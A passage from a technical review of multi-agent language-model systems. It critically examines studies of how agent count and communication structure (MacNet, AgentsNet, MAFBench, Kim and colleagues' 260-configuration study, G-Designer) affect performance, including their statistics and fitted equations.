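K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the example this gives 5.4, and the nearest odd number is 5. (The theorem's printed conditions would class the example as rising without end, but the arithmetic above and the paper's own simulation with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.4 both show a rise and then a fall.)

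Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5, for example when it checked 500 factual claims. On one hard claim, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote almost always chose that wrong answer. A curve fitted to the results for six group sizes between 2 and 100 accurately predicted the scores for other sizes, so a designer can find the best size from a small trial. The trial shows how hard the questions are for that model, which the structure label doesn't include.

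### MacNet and the logistic curve

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie et al., 2024) makes the best-known claim that communicating agents keep improving as their number grows. Its system, MacNet, puts an "actor" on each node of a graph and a "critic" on each link. The critic asks for improvements to a piece of work, and the next actor revises it. Links run in one direction and form no loops, and only the finished work passes along them, not the discussion behind it. Because the discussion isn't passed on, the text that the last agent in a fully connected graph has to read grows linearly with the number of actors instead of quadratically.

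Qian and colleagues ran six kinds of graph on GPT-3.5. Besides the chain, star, tree and mesh (here a fully connected graph), there was a layered graph and a random one, made by removing links from the mesh. They doubled the number of actors repeatedly, from 1 to 64, and fitted this curve to the results:

quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ,

where n is the number of actors. The curve starts near δ, climbs fastest around log n = α, and levels off near δ + γ, while β sets how steep the climb is. They suggest 16 actors as a reasonable size.

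Each kind of graph has its own four parameters, fitted to only seven sizes, so many rising curves that level off would fit well. The parameters also come from running the graph at several sizes, so we can't get them just from knowing that a system is a "star".

The paper's figure of more than a thousand agents includes the critics, one for each link between actors. A mesh of 64 actors has 2,016 links and therefore 2,080 agents, while a chain of 64 actors has 63 links and 127 agents. At "64 nodes", then, the mesh has about 16 times as many agents as the chain and 32 times as many links on which to revise the work.

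This difference may explain much of the curve. Qian and colleagues suggest that larger networks do better because their critics raise more kinds of problems, including rare ones. If each critic has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw, then with 16 actors at least one critic notices it 14% of the time in a chain and 70% of the time in a mesh. With 64 actors, the figures are 47% and nearly 100%. The mesh levels off sooner simply because it has more critics, and a much longer chain would catch up.

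### What "quality" measures

The curve describes "quality", an average over four tasks. Two of them, exam questions from MMLU and programming problems from HumanEval, have right answers. The other two use composite scores, which rate software projects on completeness, consistency and whether they run, and rate sentences written from a given set of words on grammar, fluency, relevance and logic.

The scores below are out of 100, for graphs of about four actors:

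| System | Exam questions | Programming | Software projects | Sentences | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| Tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| Mesh | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| Layered | 27.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
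| Random | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

On average, the chain's quality is 3.2 points above the single agent's, but it is 31 points higher on exam questions and 24 points lower on programming. All six graphs did worse than the single agent on programming. One possible reason is that actors followed 93% of the critics' suggestions, which presumably included some bad ones.

The ranking of structures also changes with the task. The mesh ranks second of the six on exam questions but last on the sentence task, while the tree ranks fifth on exam questions and first on the sentence task. Part of the spread in exam scores may come from badly formatted answers, since GPTSwarm, an earlier multi-agent system in the same comparison, scored 24%, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

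Longer output may explain some of the growth in quality. With 16 actors, the output was 7.5 times as long as with one, and Qian and colleagues note that some of their measures favour length. Quality could rise even if accuracy fell, provided the composite scores rose enough.

The claim that irregular graphs are best is based on the random graph having the highest average. The proposed explanation is that random graphs have shortcuts between distant agents. This is plausible for a large network, but a mesh of four actors has only 6 links, and removing some of them can leave an ordinary chain or star. The random graph leads the mesh by 2 points, but the significance tests in the table compare each system with the chain, so they don't test this lead. The random graph's advantage in speed is clearer, as it took about 52% less time than the mesh.

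Reversing the links significantly lowered some graphs' scores. Graphs in which work branches out did better than the same graphs reversed, where one actor must merge several versions of the work. Reversal doesn't change the number of agents or the density of links, and a designer might well give both graphs the same label.

The logistic curve may not hold more generally. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Wang and colleagues that found no significant universal pattern, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes the evidence on the number of agents as mixed. The experiments below use other tasks and protocols, so they can't confirm or refute the curve for MacNet, but they do show that adding agents can make a system whose agents communicate perform much worse.

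### Up to 100 agents that see only their neighbours

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested agents on problems that require coordination. Each agent knows only its neighbours and exchanges messages with them for a fixed number of rounds, then gives a final answer. There are five tasks:

- Consensus: all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.
- Leader election: exactly one agent declares itself leader.
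- Colouring: each agent joins a group that none of its neighbours has joined.
- Matching: agents pair up with neighbours until no two neighbours are both left over.
- Vertex cover: some agents become coordinators, so that every link has a coordinator at one end or both, with no unnecessary coordinators.

The networks had 4, 8 or 16 agents and came in three types. Small-world networks combine local clusters with a few shortcuts, scale-free networks have a small number of hubs, and Delaunay networks link points that are close together on a map. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%, averaged over the tasks. Eight of the ten models solved at least 85% of the consensus problems, but the best score on vertex cover was 73%. Performance generally fell as networks grew. Performance was close to zero on all five tasks in a separate test of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 100 agents.

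The scoring explains part of this fall. A network fails if any one agent is wrong, so larger networks can score lower even when their agents are just as accurate. If each agent is independently right 97% of the time, all the agents are right 61% of the time in a network of 16, but only 5% of the time in a network of 100.

Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them. In one vertex-cover problem, four agents running on o4-mini were all connected to one another, and three of them had worked this out and agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth announced that it was at the centre of a star network. Two of the others believed it and dropped the plan, and the team failed.

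MAFBench, the test suite in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, uses the same tasks to compare structures. It adds a chain, a hierarchy and a fully connected network to the three types above, with 4 to 100 agents and a single run of each configuration. Only the fully connected network reached consensus consistently. The costs of the consensus task with 100 agents were:

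| Structure | Rounds | Tokens, in millions | Time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3 | 2.6 | 922 |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 | 733 |
| Hierarchical | 15 | 8.3 | 959 |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 | 1,010 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 | 1,400 |

The densest network used the fewest tokens because it needed few rounds, but it wasn't the fastest. The researchers left out chains of 50 and 100 agents, which would have needed more than 40 rounds. A chain of 16 used 5.2 million tokens, compared with 0.4 million for a small-world network of the same size.

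The order was different for matching. With 50 agents, the hierarchy scored 0.80, the scale-free network 0.68 and the fully connected network 0.24. Pairing up is harder when agents have more possible partners. If 50 fully connected agents each choose a partner at random, an agent has a 1 in 49 chance of being chosen by the partner it chose. If each agent has only four neighbours, the chance is 1 in 4.

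MAFBench reports colouring scores of 0.97 or 0.98 for three structures with 100 agents, whereas Grötschla and colleagues found almost no success at that size. The two results probably use different measures, since a single run scored as pass or fail can't give 0.98. AgentsNet also has a more lenient score for colouring, the share of links whose two agents chose different groups. The number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so if the best-connected agent has 19 neighbours, choosing among the 20 groups at random would satisfy about 95% of links. High scores in large networks may therefore reflect very little coordination.

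The names are confusing here as well, because the researchers call the fully connected network "centralized". They use it to represent systems in which all communication passes through a shared environment. It finished in 3 rounds, which is the limit for a fully connected network, while the limit for a star is 5. A reader who saw only the label could wrongly conclude that agents agree best when they have a leader.

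### Why agreement favours dense networks

In a fully connected network, every agent knows all the agents' messages after one round. If they all follow the same rule, such as adopting the majority value, they reach the same answer immediately.

If each agent repeatedly adopts the majority value among itself and its neighbours, a sparse network can prevent the group from agreeing. Suppose six agents start with the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. In a fully connected network, all six adopt 0. In a chain, the fourth agent sees 0, 0 and 1 and keeps 0, while the fifth sees 0, 1 and 1 and keeps 1, so no agent changes its value, however many rounds they run.

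Agents in a chain could still succeed by relaying one agent's value, but they would first have to agree on whose. They could also succeed without any messages if all their profiles set 0 as the default choice. Density helps when agents have no shared procedure, much as Guetzkow and Simon found with groups of people, so a different protocol could remove much of the advantage.

In the consensus task, agents succeed by agreeing on either value, so neither answer is wrong. On a factual question, a dense network could bring all its agents to the same false answer just as quickly. The consensus result therefore doesn't show that fully connected systems will be more accurate.

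### From one agent to nine

Kim and colleagues tested fewer agents, from one to nine. They report that Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralized system, in which agents exchange messages as equals, performed best with fewer than seven. Because the experiment ended at nine agents, the evidence for a decline after seven comes from at most two sizes, eight and nine.

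An earlier peak for a stronger model fits their wider finding that extra agents help less when one agent already does well. But stronger models do not always peak at fewer agents, even under a simple vote. In the mix of easy and hard questions above, the best number of agents was five. A better model that raises the probability of a correct answer on the easy half from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the peak down to three, while one that raises it on the hard half from 0.4 to 0.45 moves the peak up to nine.

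Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the total number of turns, or steps taken by the agents, in a system of n agents:

turns = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 5 turns for one agent, 24 for three, 88 for seven and 132 for nine. Seven agents would take 16 times as many turns as one, so with the same total computation, each turn would get about a sixteenth as much. A larger team can therefore perform worse even if its members' messages are useful.

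The formula is risky to extrapolate beyond the small teams in the experiment, because the number of turns depends on the protocol. Under some of the other protocols, the number is easy to calculate. For MacNet, the table counts actors as agents and gives the minimum number of exchanges:

| System | 9 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 9 | 100 |
| MacNet, chain | 16 | 198 |
| Fully connected network with 3 rounds, as in MAFBench | 27 | 300 |
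| MacNet, mesh | 72 | 9,900 |
| Formula by Kim and colleagues | 132 | about 7,700 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because a turn involves different amounts of work in different systems. But the number of turns grows in proportion to the number of agents in some systems and with its square in one, so a single exponent of 1.724 can't describe both. The structure label doesn't reliably predict the number of steps either. MacNet's mesh and MAFBench's network both link every pair of agents, yet with 100 agents one takes 33 times as many steps as the other.

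## Predicting the best architecture from the task: a study of 260 configurations

The formula for the number of turns comes from a larger study in which Kim and colleagues tried to predict which structure would do best on a given task. They ran one single-agent and four multi-agent architectures on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and fitted an equation to the results. Fortune (2025) presented the work as a rubric for businesses choosing between one agent and several.

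The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations across four benchmarks. A configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. A 2026 revision added two benchmarks and raised the total to 260 configurations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) published the journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*.

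### Five architectures and six benchmarks

The architectures differ in whether there is an orchestrator and whether the agents can talk to one another:

- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together.
- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds.
- Decentralized: three agents debate as equals for three rounds.
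- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send one another some messages.

In this study, an "independent" system only concatenates its agents' outputs, without comparing them or voting. In research on debate, the term usually refers to agents that vote without communicating. Voting helped in the calibration study by Huang and colleagues, so poor results for concatenation aren't evidence against voting.

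The benchmarks all require agents to use tools and react to what they find. BrowseComp-Plus involves research across websites, Finance Agent has questions for an entry-level analyst, PlanCraft involves crafting items in Minecraft, and Workbench has office tasks such as managing email and calendars. SWE-bench Verified, which has real software problems, and Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks, were added later. Kim and colleagues used 50 or 100 tasks per configuration on the first four benchmarks but only 20 on the later two, because they are expensive to run.

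Every architecture used the same prompts and tools. The researchers also report matching the systems on iterations and reasoning tokens, but the match seems loose. The appendix settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the decentralized team 27. The centralized teams succeeded about as often as a single agent but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

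Some of the gains over a single agent may therefore come from extra work. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems to check for this. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat one attempt by a single agent, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could sample several answers.

### The winner changes with the benchmark

The table gives the average score of a single agent and how much each team's score differed from it, as a percentage of that score. The decentralized and hybrid figures for Terminal-Bench are calculated from the scores of individual models.

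| Benchmark | Tools | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 5 | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3 | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | small gain |
| Workbench | 16 | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | 4 | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
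| Terminal-Bench | 2 | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |

The largest gain is on Finance Agent, where centralized teams raise the share of tasks completed from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss is on PlanCraft, where independent teams lower it from 56.8% to 17.0%.

Each of the four team structures was the best team on at least one benchmark. Centralized teams came first on Finance Agent and last on Terminal-Bench. Independent teams did the opposite, although their lead over a single agent on Terminal-Bench was less than one percentage point. The benchmark mattered more than the structure where teams differed most from a single agent, since all four structures did much better than a single agent on Finance Agent and much worse on PlanCraft.

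Kim and colleagues nevertheless report that the ranking of architectures was stable across domains, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But when architectures are ranked by their average scores on each benchmark, only 3 of the 10 pairs of architectures are in the same order on Finance Agent and PlanCraft, which gives a tau of −0.4. The average tau across all pairs of the five benchmarks with complete figures is 0.02, about what unrelated rankings would give. Kim and colleagues don't specify what they ranked to get 0.89. Perhaps it was a property such as overhead, which depends more on the architecture than on the task.

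The label also doesn't specify which model fills which role. In a smaller test on BrowseComp-Plus, seven centralized teams that mixed two models scored between 17% and 42%, so a designer who knew only that a team was centralized could not have predicted its score to within 10 points. In all three model families, the team scored 2 to 5 points higher with the stronger model among the workers than with it as orchestrator, though these gaps are small for 100 tasks. Li and colleagues had found the reverse in debate.

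### Dividing a merger and dividing a wall

Kim and colleagues compared records of individual runs to explain the contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft. In one finance task, about a company merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's official filings, and spent five more turns following up leads one at a time, but its research was still not broad enough. In the centralized team, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

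One PlanCraft task was to craft a diorite wall. A single agent did it in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid, and crafted the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to craft. The recipe takes one instant lookup and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents contributed almost nothing, and the team spent much of its effort on messages.

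This explains the two extremes convincingly, and a designer could often judge in advance whether a task divides into separate parts. It is harder to turn that judgement into a number. Kim and colleagues score each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and suggest that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) score almost the same, and both fall on the side where teams should hurt. SWE-bench Verified scores 0.255, where teams should help, but every team did worse on it than a single agent.

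The score also depends partly on the results, because one of its three components is how much performance fell when several agents worked on the task. A designer can't know that before trying several agents on it. The researchers acknowledge that complexity alone does not predict the outcome and that the important factor is whether the task can be divided.

### A threshold at 45%

The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

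The number comes from the fitted equation. Let P be the single-agent baseline and N the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both rescaled so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The relevant part of the equation is

predicted score = … + 0.250P + 0.040N − 0.236PN + …

Raising N by one unit changes the prediction by 0.040 − 0.236P. The change is positive when P is below 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which is 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline, or about 45%.

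This point is only roughly known. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, even if the 0.236 were exact. The calculation also changes the number of agents while holding overhead, messages and everything else in the equation constant, which a designer can't do because replacing one agent with a centralized team changes them all together.

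Across the six benchmarks, the rule is fairly reliable for deciding when not to use a team, but much less reliable for predicting when a team will help. On the three benchmarks where a single agent scored above 45%, 11 of the 12 team averages were lower than the single agent's. The exception is the decentralized team on Workbench, a design that Kim and colleagues recommend for tasks of that kind. On the three benchmarks below 45%, 8 of the 12 team averages were higher, but half of those were on Finance Agent, and three of the four teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench.

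### Fifteen right out of sixteen

Kim and colleagues checked the threshold on the two added benchmarks. For each of eight models on each benchmark, they predicted whether teams would beat the single agent, based only on whether the single agent scored below 45%. They were right in 15 of the 16 cases.

However, the check compares the single agent with whichever of the four teams scored highest, and a designer doesn't know in advance which one that will be. Six of the models scored below 45% on Terminal-Bench. With these models, a centralized team beat the single agent twice, tied twice and lost twice, but the check counts all six as successes for the rule.

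In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) point out a statistical problem with such comparisons. A team's gain is its score minus the single-agent baseline. If the single agent happens to do badly in its test, the baseline is too low and the measured gain is too large. Low baselines then go with large measured gains even if the true gain is the same for every model.

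The effect can be large with only 20 tasks, because the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of about 11 points. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would make gains appear to fall by 2.4 points for every 10-point rise in the baseline. In a simulation of the 16-case check, Yang and Shi found that the rule would be right 74% of the time on average if gains really declined with ability and 60% of the time if they didn't. A score of 15 out of 16 was unlikely in both cases (4% and 1%), so it favours a real decline but does not establish one.

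Larger experiments also show that a single run can be misleading. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) retracts an 18-point gain from coordination that appeared with one random seed and did not replicate. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), two sessions with the same setup gave clearly different estimates of how the measured quantity grew with team size. Results were more repeatable when the task left agents little choice about how to organize, as in a chain.

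### What survives the corrections

The equation has 19 coefficients besides its constant. If none of them mattered, about one would still look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

A second problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. The number of tools, for instance, takes just six values, so there is much less evidence about tools than 260 results suggest. In a separate analysis, the researchers therefore treated all results from the same benchmark as related. The table gives the p-values, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant:

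| Term in the equation | Uncorrected | Corrected for 19 tests | Results grouped by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × tools | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.205 |
| Baseline × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| Model capability | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

Only the single-agent baseline passes both tests. Its coefficient shows that systems tend to score higher where a single agent scores higher, which would be true even if teams and single agents always did equally well. Kim and colleagues take this result as confirmation that the benefits of collaboration run out as a single agent improves, but that claim depends on the baseline × number of agents term, which passes neither test.

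The evidence for the other main finding, that coordination is especially harmful when a task involves many tools, is also weaker than it first appears. The term for this effect remains significant after correction for multiple tests, but not after grouping by benchmark. With six benchmarks, the tool count could easily reflect some other difference between tasks. Workbench has the most tools by far, and it is one of only three benchmarks on which decentralized teams beat a single agent.

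### What the label adds to a forecast

Kim and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test how well their equation predicts new results. They divided the configurations into five parts and predicted each part using the equation fitted to the other four. A cross-validated R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean no improvement on guessing the average.

| Information in the equation | Cross-validated R² | AIC | Parameters |
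|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability, tools, number of agents | 0.360 | −238.8 | 4 |
| + coordination measures | 0.363 | −243.2 | 10 |
| + single-agent baseline | 0.358 | −242.0 | 11 |
| + interactions between these | 0.373 | −236.3 | 20 |

The full equation (last row) has an R² only 0.013 higher than the simplest equation (first row). Its typical error is 21% lower than that of guessing the average, compared with 20% lower for the simplest equation. The full equation's R² varies across the five parts with a standard deviation of 0.170, so the improvement could be due to chance.

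The AIC column measures how well each equation fits, with a penalty for each parameter, and lower is better. The full equation has the highest AIC of the four, although the paper describes it as having the best. The version with the lowest AIC includes the coordination measures but neither the baseline nor the interactions, so it has no 45% threshold.

The coordination measures are message density, redundancy, overhead, efficiency and error amplification. The study aimed partly to test whether such continuous measures predict performance better than architecture labels. This can't be tested with its design, because each measure has one fixed value per architecture. Message density, for example, is 0.41 for every decentralized team on every benchmark and 0.39 for every centralized one. The five values together therefore carry the same information as the label.

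A regression on the labels themselves could therefore reproduce anything these numbers contribute on their own. The paper claims that its equation beats one with labels alone, but its comparison table doesn't include a labels-only equation. The table's first row also contains information about structure, because each architecture had a fixed number of agents in the main experiment.

Another problem is that the efficiency measure contains the outcome the equation is supposed to predict. The measure is an architecture's average success rate divided by its relative number of turns, and that average includes the held-out configurations. The averages also seem out of date. The table of measures gives a single-agent success rate of 46.6%, which is exactly the average over the original four benchmarks, although the table is presented as covering all six.

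A better measure of model capability improved the predictions more than all the information about coordination did. When Kim and colleagues replaced a general capability index with each model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks, R² rose from 0.373 to 0.413, but this measure requires running the benchmarks first.

### Picking the winner 87% of the time

The study's strongest claim about prediction is that its equation chose the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and an equation using only model capability was right 54%. In Google's January 2026 announcement, Kim and colleagues described this result as finding the best architecture for "87% of unseen tasks".

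The researchers held out individual configurations, not whole tasks. When they predicted how GPT-5 would do in a centralized team on Finance Agent, they had already fitted the equation to results from other models in centralized teams on Finance Agent. The test therefore doesn't show how well the equation would work for a designer with a new task. If one architecture wins for most models on a benchmark, the equation can predict well just by capturing that pattern. A fair comparison would be to pick the previous winner on each benchmark, but the paper doesn't report how often that would be right.

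The 87% also may not cover all six benchmarks. The announcement gave the same figure for the first version, before the researchers added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On those two, the best architecture varies so much between models that picking one per benchmark would be right in at most 8 of the 16 cases. Even if it were right every time on the other four, that rule would reach only 85%. The equation could choose differently for different models, so it could still reach 87%, but the researchers may not have recalculated the figure after adding the two benchmarks.

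Each configuration had 20 tasks, so which architecture wins also depends partly on chance. In 10 of the 16 cases, the best architecture tied with the second best or beat it by a single task.

A harder test is to fit the equation to five of the benchmarks and predict results on the sixth. Kim and colleagues tried this but give no figure for the result, writing only that it "highlights the challenge" of predicting success rates across different kinds of task. Comparing the two versions of the study gives some indication of the difficulty. With four benchmarks, Kim and colleagues reported a cross-validated R² of 0.513 and a coefficient of −0.408 for the diminishing benefit of extra agents. After they added two more benchmarks, the R² fell to 0.373 and the coefficient shrank to −0.236.

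They also tested the equation on three newer models, though on a benchmark it already knew. The table compares its predictions for BrowseComp-Plus with what happened:

| Architecture | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralized | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
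| Decentralized | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The predictions are the same for all three models because the models have the same capability score. They were off by an average of 6.1 points for the four kinds of team, which the researchers reasonably call fair calibration. But the equation predicted every time that the hybrid architecture would do best, and it never did. A designer who relied on that prediction would have scored 6 to 9 points below the best choice. Decentralized teams had done best on this benchmark with the older models, and choosing them again would have given the best result for Gemini 3.0 Pro and tied for the best with GPT-5.2.

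### Seventeen times the errors

Another widely repeated result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures cannot be ratios of each team's failure rate to a single agent's. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a system that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

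The figures come from an analysis of the tokens in each run's records. Kim and colleagues describe them as an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. That estimate is hard to interpret for independent agents, which exchange no messages and, according to the same paper, had a coordination failure rate of 0%.

For failed tasks, the researchers give ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. From the average success rates, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralized teams failed almost exactly as often. The rates for particular kinds of error do suggest that an orchestrator catches some mistakes:

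| Type of error | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |

Independent teams made errors about as often as a single agent, while centralized and decentralized teams made fewer. Most of the reduction in errors therefore came with communication of either kind, and the orchestrator added only a little more. All of these differences are far smaller than a factor of 17.

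Error amplification also contributed little to the equation. Neither its main effect (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was significant. Its interaction with the single-agent baseline was significant only before correction for the number of tests. Because the measure has only one value for each architecture, the equation could not have separated its effect from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

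### A test with customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer-service conversations, which the original study had not covered. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company while following written rules. In the telephone tasks, the customer can also take actions, such as changing settings on the phone.

They compared a single agent with a centralized team running on the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talks to the customer, a second agent uses the database, and a third gives advice on the rules. Each team had a limit on the tokens it could write per conversation, set at four times what a single agent used in a fairly long one. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, most of them newer than those in the original study. The table shows five of the results:

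| Model and domain | One agent | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telephone | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, telephone | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telephone | 91.3% | 10.7% |

Only the first two rows are clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team should help, and the team did much worse in both. Of the 13 cases that passed the basic technical checks, the team did worse in 12 and about the same in the other, GPT-5-nano on airline tasks. In that case, the team gained 10 points when the researchers changed the model that played the customer, so a detail of the test unrelated to the team's structure could decide whether the team appeared to help.

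The token limit explains some of the losses. In the last row, 68% of the team's conversations ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the three cases at or below 45%, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team also had a serious design fault. The orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools. As a result, when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about 25% of the time. A correction raised this rate to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment with it. A better-designed team might have done considerably better under the same label.

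These results contradict the rule as a guide to choosing a centralized team. They don't contradict the original data, where centralized teams also lost to a single agent on Terminal-Bench, even though the single agent's score was low. The results don't settle whether teams help less as models improve. The gain from using a team is estimated to fall by about 4 points for every 10-point rise in ability (a slope of −0.41), but the confidence interval for the slope runs from −1.51 to 0.68.

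*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) provides some support for diminishing returns with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Existing multi-agent systems gained little or got worse with more agents, as Kim and colleagues would expect. The paper attributes this to agents having to read an unlimited amount of text from one another. Its own system, in which agents publish messages to a shared store without waiting for one another, kept improving up to 128 agents.

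## Systems that design the communication graph for each task

Kim and colleagues tried to pick the best of five architectures for a benchmark. Some programs, such as EIB-Learner, instead create a new communication graph for every question. If the best structure depends on the task, such a program should beat the best fixed structure. It should also do so on kinds of task it never trained on, because otherwise it may only have learned what works on one benchmark.

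### How G-Designer draws a graph

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *G-Designer*, describe one such program in detail. It starts from a question, a set of agents and a simple initial graph, which in their experiments was a chain. It then works in five steps:

1. A small embedding model turns each agent's description (its language model, role and tools) into a vector of 384 numbers, and does the same with the question.
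2. The program adds the question to the graph as an extra node with links to all agents. A graph neural network passes information along the links, so each agent's vector comes to reflect the question and the agent's neighbours.
3. For each possible link, a second network turns the vectors of the two agents and the question into a score ω. The link appears with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−ω)), which is 50% for a score of 0 and 88% for a score of 2.
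4. A refinement step looks for a graph close to both this sketch and the initial chain, with a penalty intended to keep it sparse.
5. The agents talk over the resulting graph for three rounds, and a summarizer agent gives the answer.

During training, the program samples ten graphs and raises the probability of those that lead to right answers. It trains on only 40 or 80 questions from a benchmark and is tested on the rest. Training changes the links but not the agents' roles or prompts. The program leaves out agents it treats as unnecessary. For a simple programming problem, measuring the length of a string, it kept only two of five agents, an algorithm designer that sends messages to a programmer. It produced denser graphs for harder problems, so no single structure label fits the system.

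The penalty in step 4 is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, not a count of links. It is 4 for a one-way chain of five agents and 2 for a one-way star, although both have four links. The distinction hardly matters in practice, since removing the penalty lowered accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) only from 95.0% to 94.4%.

### Gains over the best fixed structure

Zhang and colleagues compared G-Designer with fixed structures of five GPT-4 agents. The last column gives its lead, in percentage points, over whichever fixed structure in the table did best:

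| Test (number of questions) | Chain | Star | Tree | Complete | Random | Debate | G-Designer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (153) | 82.4 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 0.7 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 85.6 | 85.6 | 84.6 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 90.2 | 95.1 | 4.8 |
| MultiArith (600) | 94.4 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP (1,000) | 83.4 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 85.4 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 1.3 |
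| AQuA (254) | 70.9 | 68.6 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 74.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval (164) | 80.9 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 89.9 | 6.1 |
| Average | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 87.0 | 89.8 | 2.8 |

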